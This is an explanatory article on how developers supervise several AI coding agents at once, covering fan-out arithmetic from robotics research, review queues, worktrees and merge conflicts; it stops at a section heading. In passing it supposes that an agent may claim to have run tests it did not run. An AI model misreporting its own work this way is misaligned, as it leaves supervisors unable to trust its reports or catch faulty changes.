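# How people supervise several AI coding agents at once

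## What does supervising several coding agents involve?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a codebase, runs commands and tests, and continues over many steps without a prompt for each. Many software developers now run several at once, each on its own task. They write less code and spend more time deciding what each agent should do, noticing when one has stopped, answering questions from the agents, and judging whether each agent's work should go into the product. The person who does this is the agents' supervisor and remains responsible for what they produce.

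Earlier AI tools gave people less to supervise. Code completion suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, and a chat assistant answers one question at a time, so the person sees each piece of code as it arrives. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) describe agents as more autonomous, because an agent can take a written task description and return a complete proposed change.

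A session is one continuous run of a coding agent, with its own conversation and memory. That memory is limited by the context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once, including the instructions, the files the agent has read, and the output of its commands. Separate sessions do not share a context window, so an agent in one terminal has no access to what the developer explained to an agent in another, unless the developer repeats it or writes it down where both agents can read it.

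The other basic terms come from Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, and from sites such as GitHub that host Git projects. A repository holds a project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the shared code until somebody merges it. A worktree is a working copy of the repository that has its own files and branch but shares the repository's history. Two agents in separate worktrees can edit the same file without overwriting each other's work, but their edits may still conflict when the branches are merged. A diff is the list of lines a change adds, removes or alters. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch into the shared code, with its diff, discussion and test results. Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of each proposed change.

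### One developer, three sessions

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for three tickets: a feature in the frontend (the part of the program that users see), a bug in the backend (the part that runs on the server), and a set of tests. In *The future of agentic coding*, Osmani (2026) divides a feature in the same way and ends up with three pull requests. The example below combines the two and adds some details.

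Before starting the sessions, the developer has to know whether the tasks are independent. For example, the frontend shows data that the backend sends. If the bug fix changes the format of that data, the frontend and backend sessions depend on each other even though they never edit the same file, and the tests depend on both. She also has to know which version of the code each session starts from.

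Partway through, the backend agent stops to ask for clarification. No error or alert appears, so she first has to notice that it has stopped. To answer well, she also has to remember what she asked for and find out what the agent has tried. The frontend and test agents keep working while she types, so what she knows about them goes out of date.

Then the frontend agent reports that it has finished. She reviews the result and asks the agent to add a dark theme, so the finished session starts running again. She can check the diff to see whether the agent changed anything she had not asked for. She needs the CI results or the command log to tell whether it ran the tests or only said it had.

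The test agent finishes too, and all its tests pass. But if it worked in its own worktree, it tested the backend as it was when the agent started, with the bug still in it. Tests written against the faulty behaviour could even fail once the bug is fixed, making the fix look like a mistake.

When she is ready to merge, she has three pull requests that have each passed CI. Unless she has set it up otherwise, CI tested each branch without the other two. Once she merges the backend fix, the frontend and test branches are out of date. Osmani allows for this by having the test agent revise its work if the other agents' code changes during integration. She must therefore know which combination of changes CI has tested. After the last merge, she must check that nothing is left over, such as an unanswered question or a dark theme on a branch she forgot.

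### With or without an orchestrator

The three agents in this example have no information about one another, so the developer has to relay anything one agent needs to be told about another. In a different arrangement, an orchestrator sits between the developer and the agents. An orchestrator is a program or agent that assigns work to other agents and tracks their progress.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes how subagents work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main agent starts a subagent with a message that describes its job. The subagent works on the same files as the main agent, keeps its own conversation, and reports back when it finishes. In the system that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) presents, only the main agent can edit the to-do list, because several subagents writing to it at once could leave it inconsistent.

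This means the supervisor follows one conversation instead of three. But she is reading the main agent's account of the subagents' reports, and details can be lost in either the reports or the account.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding-agent systems, found that seven have a coordinator with workers, but use them mostly to explore a codebase in parallel and seldom to write code in parallel. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compared three coding agents and found large differences in when they begin to delegate. Because each session can start its own agents, a developer running three independent sessions may at times have a dozen agents at work.

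### How the practice spread

In January 2026, Osmani listed five tools from the previous year that take a task, work on it in the background and return a branch or a pull request: GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Google's Jules, the cloud version of Codex, Claude Code for the web, and Cursor's background agents. With these tools, a person can run several agents at once by submitting several tasks.

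By the autumn of 2025, experienced engineers were trying out several agents at once, some of them with misgivings. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had first doubted parallel agents were useful, because one agent already produced code faster than he could review it. He came to use them for work that needs little review: research questions, explanations of existing code, small maintenance jobs such as clearing a warning, and changes he had specified in detail. He still reviewed only one significant change at a time. In *New trend*, a newsletter article from the same autumn, Gergely wrote that he had heard of only senior engineers succeeding with parallel agents. He also quoted Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, who had cut back on them because "it's only so much my mind can review!"

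Coding agents were common by the summer of 2026. In a JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July, 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026). *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found them "ubiquitous" in its sample. Willison (2026), who had been sceptical the previous autumn, wrote in September that working through agents had taken off at OpenAI in 2026, as it had for nearly everyone else.

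It is much less certain how many people run several agents at once. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) polled 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Of those using agents, 69% reported a single agent, 17% several specialised agents, and 16% overlapping or coordinated ones. These categories fit parallel sessions poorly, because somebody who opens Claude Code in three windows might answer "single agent". The figures are probably also out of date, since JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code rose from 18% in January to 39% by mid-year. Still, the survey is a useful check on enthusiasts' accounts, because most people who used agents in spring 2026 did not think of themselves as running a team of them.

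### What fourteen developers reported

In mid-June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who supervise several coding agents at once, for a study published that September. In each hour-long interview, they asked the developer to share their screen and walk through a real project. All 14 worked at Microsoft Research, seven of them as PhD interns, and had answered a call for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions in parallel. The study's numbers are the participants' own estimates, and the sample was small and drawn from one research laboratory, so they describe early adopters.

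By those estimates, participants spent 45.3% of their coding time running parallel sessions, 48.6% using a single AI session, and 6.1% coding without AI. Eight of the 14 reported running three sessions at once, the most common setup. The most sessions each participant had run at once on their own machine ranged from three to eight, and one participant had sent small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

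Participants began running several agents because working with one left them idle, much as a slow compiler used to, so they started another while they waited. One participant, who ran five or six sessions, described being "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect", and all 14 reported some overhead from coordinating and monitoring. Osmani, by contrast, expects the human effort to fall mainly at the start and end of a task, with little needed in between. The interviews are better evidence on this point than Osmani's sketch, at least for sessions that run on a developer's own screen and stop to ask questions.

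From the transcripts Long and colleagues drew five practices, which they call planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

Before launching the agents, participants broke a large goal into smaller tasks, picked one to watch closely and left the others for later checks, and wrote down the relevant files, the constraints and what would count as success. This is a change from the habit described in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors where developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went. Refining requests this way is easy with one agent, but with three, every refinement requires the developer to switch between agents.

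Eleven of the 14 participants isolated their sessions by splitting code and tasks so that agents would not touch one another's output, and some also used branches or worktrees. Two were more cautious and ran parallel sessions only on separate projects. One let the work overlap and resolved the conflicts afterwards. A participant who had tried overlapping work in one repository found that it took "more time later reconciling all of the differences" than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

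After concentrating on one window, one participant could not remember or find what they had told the agent in another. To make up for what they did not remember, seven participants kept text files of decisions, attempts and remaining work, which they read themselves and also gave to the agent in the next session.

To observe their agents, ten people arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance, but the windows were too small to show detail. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. With either layout, people often missed an update when they looked away, even briefly.

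Triage means deciding which session needs attention now. Participants said they stepped in when a session had finished, an agent had asked a question, an error had occurred, or something was taking far too long, such as a three-minute deployment still running after ten minutes. They most consistently missed the questions and errors, the two signals that called for an immediate response. This may be partly because many participants watched for a spinner or blinking dot to stop, which shows that the agent has stopped but not whether it has finished, failed, or is waiting for an answer.

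The five practices describe what the interviewees did, but the interviews cannot show that the practices work. Long and colleagues later built a tool around the practices and tested it.

### Supervisory control

The idea of supervisory control is much older than coding agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how a person might control a remotely operated underwater machine when a computer handles part of the job. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn a supervisor's general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the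 computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result. One person may supervise many automated systems, and because these act partly on their own, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in them. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted such systems to present only the information needed for a decision and to alert the person to conditions that require attention. They also recognized that an operator has to judge how far to trust a system's reports on its own performance. This is harder with coding agents because they write those reports in fluent prose.

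### Running, changed, finished

A person supervising several coding agents can lose track of what is running, what has changed, or what is finished. They can lose track of any one of these while still following the other two.

Knowing what is running means knowing which sessions exist, which task each one has, and whether its agent is working, waiting or stuck. The Microsoft Research participants described losing track of this more vividly than any other loss. At first it mainly wastes time, which one participant called "wasting my agent's time". The person can catch up by looking at the live sessions, provided they can still tell which window belongs to which task.

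Knowing what has changed means knowing how the code now differs from the code the person last understood. A developer watching the sessions could notice every question within seconds and still not know what the agents did to the login page. Programmers who write their own code learn much of this as they write. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of logged sessions from real users, found that in 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user committed (saved to the project's history). That share grew from under 20% to over 50% during the eight months of the study. In such sessions, the person learns what changed from the diff or from somebody's description of it. One of the 14 interviewees relied on descriptions: "I read quite a bit of markdown files... I'm not looking at code."

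Knowing which work is finished is hard because "finished" can mean several things. It can mean that the agent has reported completion, that CI has passed the branch, that the supervisor has read and accepted the work, or that somebody has merged it and it still works alongside everything else merged that day. A developer who has seen three sessions stop and read all three diffs can still mistakenly tell a colleague that a bug is fixed when the fix is still on an unmerged branch.

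## How many agents can one person supervise?

As a developer adds agents, there comes a point where another one adds nothing because the developer has no time for it. Robotics researchers call this limit fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy at once. They began estimating it in the early 2000s for people directing ground robots, and later for people supervising drones. The same calculation works for coding agents, and it gives quite a small number once the developer has to review their output.

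### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines neglect time (NT) as how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention before it reaches an obstacle or wanders off course. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it going again, including the time spent thinking.

For a coding agent, neglect time (NT) runs from the developer's last instruction until the agent finishes, gets stuck or stops doing anything useful. Ten minutes spent editing the wrong folder don't count toward NT, even though the agent looks busy. Interaction time (IT) is the time the developer spends reading what the agent has done, deciding what it should do next, and telling it.

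Each agent therefore goes through a cycle of NT + IT minutes and occupies the person for IT of them. Dividing the whole cycle by the occupied part gives the number of agents that fit:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

In the formula NT/IT + 1, the 1 is the agent the person is dealing with now, and NT/IT is how many others can work in the meantime. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that a more autonomous robot leaves its operator with free time that can be spent on more robots.

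This version has the person responding the moment a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT), the time a drone spends waiting for its operator. A drone waits either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. The formula becomes:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

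Interaction time (IT) includes the time an operator needs to get their bearings after switching to a drone, because the operator is already attending to that drone. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit and do not expect it to predict exactly how many drones a given person can handle.

In a test of the idea, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour missions. Waits caused by problems the operator hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds, while waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds. In the busier mission, unnoticed problems accounted for 72% of the delay. Including the waits lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator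 vetoed it within 30 seconds.

The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. But the main finding fits the interviews by Long and colleagues, whose participants sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer. When the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested fixes, operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, which is a warning for dashboard designers.

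### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent works usefully for 12 minutes at a stretch and then needs 3 minutes of a developer's time. It occupies her for 3 minutes in every 15, so she can run five such agents.

If each cycle takes 2 minutes longer, because the agent sits unnoticed or she has to scroll back and remember what she asked for, fan-out falls to 3.4. The total is the same whether those minutes count as WT or IT.

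Neither figure includes time to read code. If each stretch of agent work ends in a change that takes 15 minutes to review, interaction time (IT) rises to 18 minutes and fan-out falls to 1.6, which means the developer can run one agent all the time and a second some of the time.

| Situation | NT (min) | IT (min) | WT (min) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short interactions only | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
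| Plus waiting and recovering context | 12 | 3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Plus 15 minutes of review | 12 | 18 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Two-hour runs, review still 15 minutes | 120 | 18 | 2 | 7 |
| Two-hour runs, review 45 minutes | 120 | 48 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Two-hour runs, review 150 minutes | 120 | 153 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that can work alone for longer barely increases fan-out if review time grows in proportion. If NT grows tenfold to 120 minutes and nothing else changes, fan-out rises to 7. However, an agent that works for two hours will often change more code than one that works for 12 minutes. If review time also grows tenfold, to 150 minutes, fan-out is only 1.8.

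A two-hour run does not always take much longer to review than a short one, because the agent may spend most of the time running tests or hunting for a bug that takes one line to fix. But agents can write code much faster than people can read it. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused human reads 20 to 40. A long run also contains more decisions that the developer did not see, and a wrong assumption in the first ten minutes can spoil all the work that follows.

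Longer runs can also take more effort at the start. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that has a long neglect time but only accepts instructions in formal logic. Writing those instructions takes so long that the operator ends up worse off. Similarly, if a developer spends an hour writing a specification so that an agent can run for two hours, that hour counts as interaction time (IT).

The limit on review applies however long the agents run. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C. Here V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the time needed to review each one, and C is the reviewers' available time. The five agents in the first row of the table together finish 20 stretches of work an hour. If every stretch produced a change that took 15 minutes to review, an hour of their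 work would require five hours of review.

A higher fan-out also doesn't necessarily mean more output. Slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 study by Olsen and Wood with simulated robots, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one of them moving all the time. Likewise, with faster coding agents, a developer may be able to run fewer at once but get more done.

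### Where the formula fails

Olsen and Wood gave eight people 18 robots each and had them compete to find ten targets in a maze, with prize money for the fastest. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once. It was 1.46 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.11 for robots that could plan a way around nearby obstacles. In a less cluttered maze, the planning robots reached 9.09. One person's fan-out can therefore change severalfold with the ability of the machines and the difficulty of the task, so a single number for coding agents would not hold across different agents and tasks.

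One attempt to measure neglect time put a robot in a maze by itself and timed how long it kept going. This overestimated how long people would leave it alone, because they saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or did not trust the robot to get round small obstacles. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out. The paper's own model predicts that fan-out will fall further below its limit as the operator's estimate gets worse. A developer who checks every two minutes on an agent that could safely run for 20 makes little use of its ability to work alone. If she leaves it for an hour, it may spend 40 minutes idle or going wrong.

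Interaction time (IT) also changes with the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to calculate from it. Olsen and Wood divide IT into choosing which robot needs attention, recovering the context, solving the problem and giving the command. The first two should take longer as robots are added. When Olsen and Wood lowered the screen resolution so that the maze no longer fitted on the display, the effort per interaction rose by 25% to 46%. A developer who has to search through terminal windows also spends extra effort on each interaction.

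With an NT of 12 minutes and an IT of 3, five agents keep a developer fully occupied only if they take turns perfectly. If the times vary randomly around those averages, with many short ones and a few long ones (the exponential distribution used in queueing theory), two agents will often need her at once, and at other times none will. On average, about 3.2 agents are working, 0.8 are getting her attention and one is waiting. The average request waits 3.7 minutes, longer than it takes to answer, even though she has nothing to do for a fifth of the time. With three agents, the average wait is 1.4 minutes.

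Waits get longer when task lengths vary more. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI-generated work as it arrives. In the model, the average wait before review is the average task length multiplied by two factors. The first is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's time already in use. This factor is 1 at 50%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. The second is (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of task lengths divided by their average.

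Suppose nine reviews in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes an hour. The average is 10.5 minutes, but work waits about three and a half times as long as it would if every review took 10.5 minutes. This estimate assumes that new work keeps arriving however long the queue gets. That assumption fits an orchestrator drawing tasks from a backlog better than a developer with five terminals, because an agent that is waiting for her cannot make another request.

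Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In the first row of the table, five agents keep the developer busy 100% of the time. To stay below 70%, she could run only three. Three would take 60% of her time, and a fourth would bring it to 80%.

A person with too much to review can also review less. Bartolucci and Vivo derive that the rational response to a growing queue is to let more drafts through unchecked and spend less time on the ones that are checked. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Skimming also shortens interaction time (IT), so the fan-out formula gives a higher number of agents even though the developer's approval has become less reliable.

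### From three sessions to 50 agents

Published figures for coding agents range from about three to 50 per person. Most of the gap comes from counting different things.

At the low end, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* that most engineers at OpenAI could comfortably manage three to five Codex sessions before their productivity dropped. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what and moved between terminals to get stalled agents working again. These were interactive sessions that an engineer personally started, steered and reviewed. The estimate is one company's impression and isn't based on measurements, but it agrees with the interviews by Long and colleagues, where three sessions was the most common setup. Better tools seem to raise the number only a little. In an experiment by Long and colleagues,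 their supervision tool increased the peak number of agents by an average of one. OpenAI's team instead built Symphony, an orchestrator that assigns agents to open tasks so that engineers don't have to steer each session.

At the high end, one engineer at Amazon Web Services may be running up to 50 agents simultaneously, according to Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for the company's Kiro coding product (Doerrfeld 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). Her team uses a workflow in which different agents plan, write, review and fix code and open pull requests, often at the same time, so the 50 can include several agents working on one change, some of them checking the others. With five agents per change, for example, 50 agents would be working on ten changes. The figure is a maximum, and Doerrfeld does not report a typical number or how much of the resulting code the engineer reads.

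Kam's account still helps explain how such a number is possible. She describes the engineer's job as splitting up the work and writing down conventions beforehand so that each agent can run with as little interruption as possible. In the formula's terms, her team is trying to raise NT and hand much of the interaction to other agents. That may well let one engineer keep 50 agents running, but it doesn't mean the engineer could answer questions from all 50 or say what each one had changed.

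Neither company measured how many agents were working at a typical moment. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this for seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. When at least one session was active, six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 active main agents, and the seventh averaged 2.32. Counting the subagents those agents started raised his average only to 2.74.

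That seventh person often had ten or more terminal sessions open, four times as many as he had agents working. He wrote detailed plans and checking instructions before starting, used worktrees to work on several pull requests in one repository, and had agents that sometimes ran on their own for one to three hours or more. METR's average is similar to Olsen and Wood's measure of fan-out in their mazes, although nobody had asked METR's staff to keep as many agents busy as they could. Agents have improved since January, so the same people might average more today. Whether a figure counts open sessions or working agents affects it more than most differences between people do.

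### Waiting, switching and fatigue

The formula assumes that a person can spend neglect time on another agent. Whether she can depends partly on how long that time lasts and whether she can predict when it will end. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) examines the short waits that agents create, based on interviews with 12 people who use agents every day, not only for coding. One said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent for mistakes, which felt like wasted time, and one participant reported missing the end of a run "all the time" despite looking out for it. Eleven said they switched to other work, and some became absorbed in it for longer than they had intended.

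Pu and colleagues then observed 16 people making videos or small web applications with an agent, with and without a side chat called Sidecar, which let them ask about the running work and showed decisions the agent had made. The median wait was 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, they felt less distracted but reported more mental workload, partly because they had to make sense of the suggestions.

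The experiment shows that a short wait leaves little time for other work, though each participant was waiting for only one agent, so it does not show what happens with five. With an NT of 75 seconds and an IT of 3 minutes, fan-out is only 1.4, not counting the time needed to recover context. Many participants building web applications wanted to use their waits to review pull requests or work with other agents. For runs of about a minute, the arithmetic suggests they would do better to stay with the first agent or give it a larger task.

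The evidence on fatigue comes only from surveys and interviews. Researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for an article published in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, which the researchers call "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said yes. The figure was 18% in software engineering and development, according to ITPro, and 26% in marketing.

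In *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), people whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Respondents reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, and much lower productivity when they used four or more.

That threshold isn't comparable with OpenAI's three to five sessions, because the survey counted tools. A developer with six Claude Code sessions uses one tool, while somebody with a chatbot, a transcription service, an image generator and a search assistant uses four without supervising any agent. The brain-fry question also relied on respondents to attribute their own tiredness to AI, and people who take on more AI tools may have had heavier workloads to begin with. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people find overseeing AI tiring, but it provides very little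 evidence about how many agents are too many.

### Measuring the time saved

If a developer's fifth agent takes more attention than it saves, a good measurement of time should show it. Time has become harder to measure well, partly because people run several agents at once.

In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a new experiment that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly assigned it to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. In February, METR (2026) reported that the data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. Some developers found it hard to say how long a task took because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

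Task times can be misleading when a developer runs several agents at once. Suppose she runs three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, each of which would have taken her 40 minutes by hand. If she times each task from start to finish, each appears to have taken 50% longer with AI, even though she did two hours' work in one. She could instead record only the minutes she spent on each task, but then she has to decide how to count the time she spent switching between them, and she may not remember it.

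METR thought this was a smaller problem than the tasks and people missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. These problems limit how much the results can be trusted. METR estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect.

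The transcript study avoids counting the same minutes several times when a person runs parallel sessions. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts a window once if the person typed a message to an agent during it, however many sessions they were using. A language model then estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The window count is weakest at measuring review, because it leaves out some of the time when a developer reads a diff for 20 minutes without typing.

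By this measure, METR's seven staff finished their AI-assisted tasks between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. The man with the most agents running had the highest estimate, 11.6. METR suggests that experiments in which developers do one task at a time may therefore understate what AI can do for them. But it treats the estimates as a soft upper bound on the real gain, and cannot show that running more agents caused the higher ones. People with more agents may also give them less important work. When METR checked eight pull requests from one staff member, about half of the estimated time was for work that person would not have done without AI.

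## How is work divided so that agents do not collide?

The fan-out formula treats agents' tasks as independent. In a shared codebase, one agent's change can overwrite or break another's, and fixing the conflict can use up the time the extra agent saved. Tasks interfere in three main ways.

In a shared-file conflict, two agents edit the same part of the same file. If they work in one directory, the later edit may overwrite the earlier one. If they work on separate branches, Git stops the merge until somebody decides what the combined file should contain. Git can usually combine edits to distant parts of a file automatically.

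In an output dependency, one task needs something that another produces. For example, an agent writing a page that shows refund totals has to know what the refund function returns, and it guesses if that function doesn't exist yet.

In a behavioural conflict, which researchers call a semantic conflict, each change works on its own and the two merge without trouble, but the combined program does the wrong thing.

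### A clean merge that breaks the program

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example in which two agents work on code that looks up prices. This version is slightly adapted:

```python
# Agent A keeps a copy of each price it has looked up
saved = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in saved:
        saved[item] = database[item]
    return saved[item]

def set_price(item, price):
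    database[item] = price
    saved.pop(item, None)          # discard the old copy

# Agent B, starting from the original code, adds a bulk update
def set_prices(new_prices):
    database.update(new_prices)    # the old copies remain
```

Suppose a lamp costs 100 and somebody has already looked it up. A bulk update changes the price to 80 in the database, but `get_price` still returns the saved 100. Agent A's tests pass because its branch has no bulk update, and agent B's pass because its branch has no saved copies. To catch the fault, a test on the merged code has to read a price, update it in bulk and read it again.

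Two pull requests can merge without a conflict and still break the code. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, describe a case in which one pull request adds a required argument to a function and another adds a call that omits it. In many languages the build fails, but in Python the error may appear only when that call runs.

Telling an agent that another agent is working on related code does little to prevent collisions. In an experiment from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026), one agent renamed an invoice field and changed it from dollars to cents while another wrote code to total the invoices. The totals were wrong in every run where the second agent got no warning or only a vague one. When told the exact change beforehand, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. Muku was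 testing his own planning tool, which also set the merge order, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of earlier notice from that of better information.

### Working in separate worktrees

For a ticket that adds a CSV export, the steps of working in a worktree are:

1. **Create the branch and directory.** `git worktree add -b csv-export ../csv-export origin/main` does both, starting from the most recently fetched version of the main branch.
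2. **Set it up.** The new directory contains only files that Git tracks, so the developer or agent installs the project's dependencies and copies in local settings, such as the `.env` file that often holds passwords and database addresses.
3. **Run the agent** in that directory.
4. **Test and commit** the result there.
5. **Update from the main branch.** `git fetch` and `git merge origin/main` bring in whatever has been merged since the agent started. Any conflict appears here, away from the shared code. The tests then need another run, because this is the first time the change has run alongside the others.
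6. **Merge** the branch, usually through a pull request. Every other open branch is now out of date.
7. **Clean up** with `git worktree remove ../csv-export`, then delete the branch.

Updating takes more time as branches accumulate. If five branches finish together and the developer updates each one just before merging it, she needs four updates and four extra test runs. If she updates every remaining branch after each merge, she needs ten of each.

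Claude Code can create the worktree. According to Anthropic's documentation, the worktree starts from the remote repository's default branch unless the developer changes a setting, so the new session lacks any work that exists only on her machine. A session that depends on another agent's unmerged work has to start from that agent's branch. Claude Code prompts the developer before removing a worktree that contains work, and choosing "remove" deletes both the work and its branch.

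A developer could instead leave all the agents in one directory and tell each one which files to avoid. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared this with worktrees, using a manager agent that assigned work to several others, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the task was to build Python libraries with a given file structure, a single agent scored 53.1%, several agents with instructions 56.1%, and several agents with worktrees 59.1%. When the task was to reproduce research papers, with no given file structure to show which files belonged to which task, agents with instructions scored 55.5%, below the single agent's 57.2%, while agents with worktrees scored 63.3%.

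### What a worktree does not isolate

Two worktrees with the same `.env` file normally connect to the same database. If one agent renames a column, the other's tests start failing because of a change that isn't in its own diff, and it may "fix" code that was correct. The agents also share the computer's network ports. If both start the application on port 3000, the second copy fails to start, and its agent may test the first agent's version by mistake. Agents with the same credentials have the same permissions, use up the same rate limits, and can change the same account with an outside service, such as a payment provider's test system.

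A worktree is not a security boundary. Claude Code blocks a session in a worktree from directly editing the main copy of the project, but a shell command such as `cp` can still write to the main copy. If the developer tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command in one worktree, the approval normally applies in the repository's other worktrees too.

Giving each agent its own port and test database solves many of these problems. A container, which has its own files, processes and network, is more practical when every agent has to run the whole application or when their tasks need different system software. Separate machines make sense for heavy builds, different operating systems, or code the developer doesn't trust, since containers on one machine share its operating-system kernel. None of these methods keeps agents from interfering with each other through an outside service. For example,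 two machines with the same payment key still act on the same account, so each agent needs its own test account or a simulated service.

### A plan for five tickets

Long and colleagues illustrate their planning tool with five tickets in two projects. Three tickets fix pagination in a support portal's ticket list, add a CSV export, and improve what users see when the list is empty. The other two make a data-import program retry failed imports and add tests for the retries. The pagination fix and the export both change `tickets.py`, so they have a shared-file conflict. The tests depend on how many times the program retries and what it does after the last failure, so they have an output dependency on the retry ticket.

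With invented times, the order looks like this:

```text
Fix pages (20 min)     ->  CSV export (30 min)     both edit tickets.py
Empty list (15 min)
Add retries (30 min)   ->  Test retries (25 min)   tests need the retry rules
```

The page fix, the empty list and the retries can all start immediately. The export could also go before the page fix, because the arrow between them is only there to stop two agents from working in the same file. The retry tests have to come after the retries.

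However many agents there are:

finishing time ≥ the larger of (longest chain) and (total work ÷ number of agents)

The work totals 120 minutes, and its longest chain, the retries and their tests, takes 55 minutes. Three agents can finish in 55 minutes. A fourth would have nothing to start, so adding it would save no time. Two agents with one project each would finish in 65 minutes, so the third saves only ten.

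Waiting for the developer's review also lengthens the chain. In Long and colleagues' tool, a dependent task starts only after she has confirmed the one before it. If the finished retries wait 20 minutes for her review, the total rises from 55 minutes to 75, and adding another agent gives her one more session to check. She should therefore start with work that is holding up another task.

Changing the tickets can save more time than adding agents. If the export goes in a new file and the developer writes down the retry rules beforehand, all five tasks can start at once. Three agents then need 45 minutes and four need 35. But those rules have to be complete, or the agents may each fill the gaps differently.

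A developer may not know about these connections beforehand. In the example, the overlap in `tickets.py` surprises her because she has never worked on that file. She can ask an agent to predict which files each ticket will change. In Long and colleagues' experiment, eight people used the planning tool first and then worked without it. Six of them said they applied what they had learned from the tool, particularly by asking about shared files and task order. Some board software, such as Cline's Kanban, can start linked tasks in sequence, each in its own worktree.

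Leaving out an essential task can do more harm than putting tasks in the wrong order. In one of Geng and Neubig's runs, the manager never assigned a file that much of the library depended on, and the result passed 8.7% of the tests. When the manager assigned that file in another run on the same library, 34.3% passed. A single agent passed 17.4%.

### Conflicts between real pull requests

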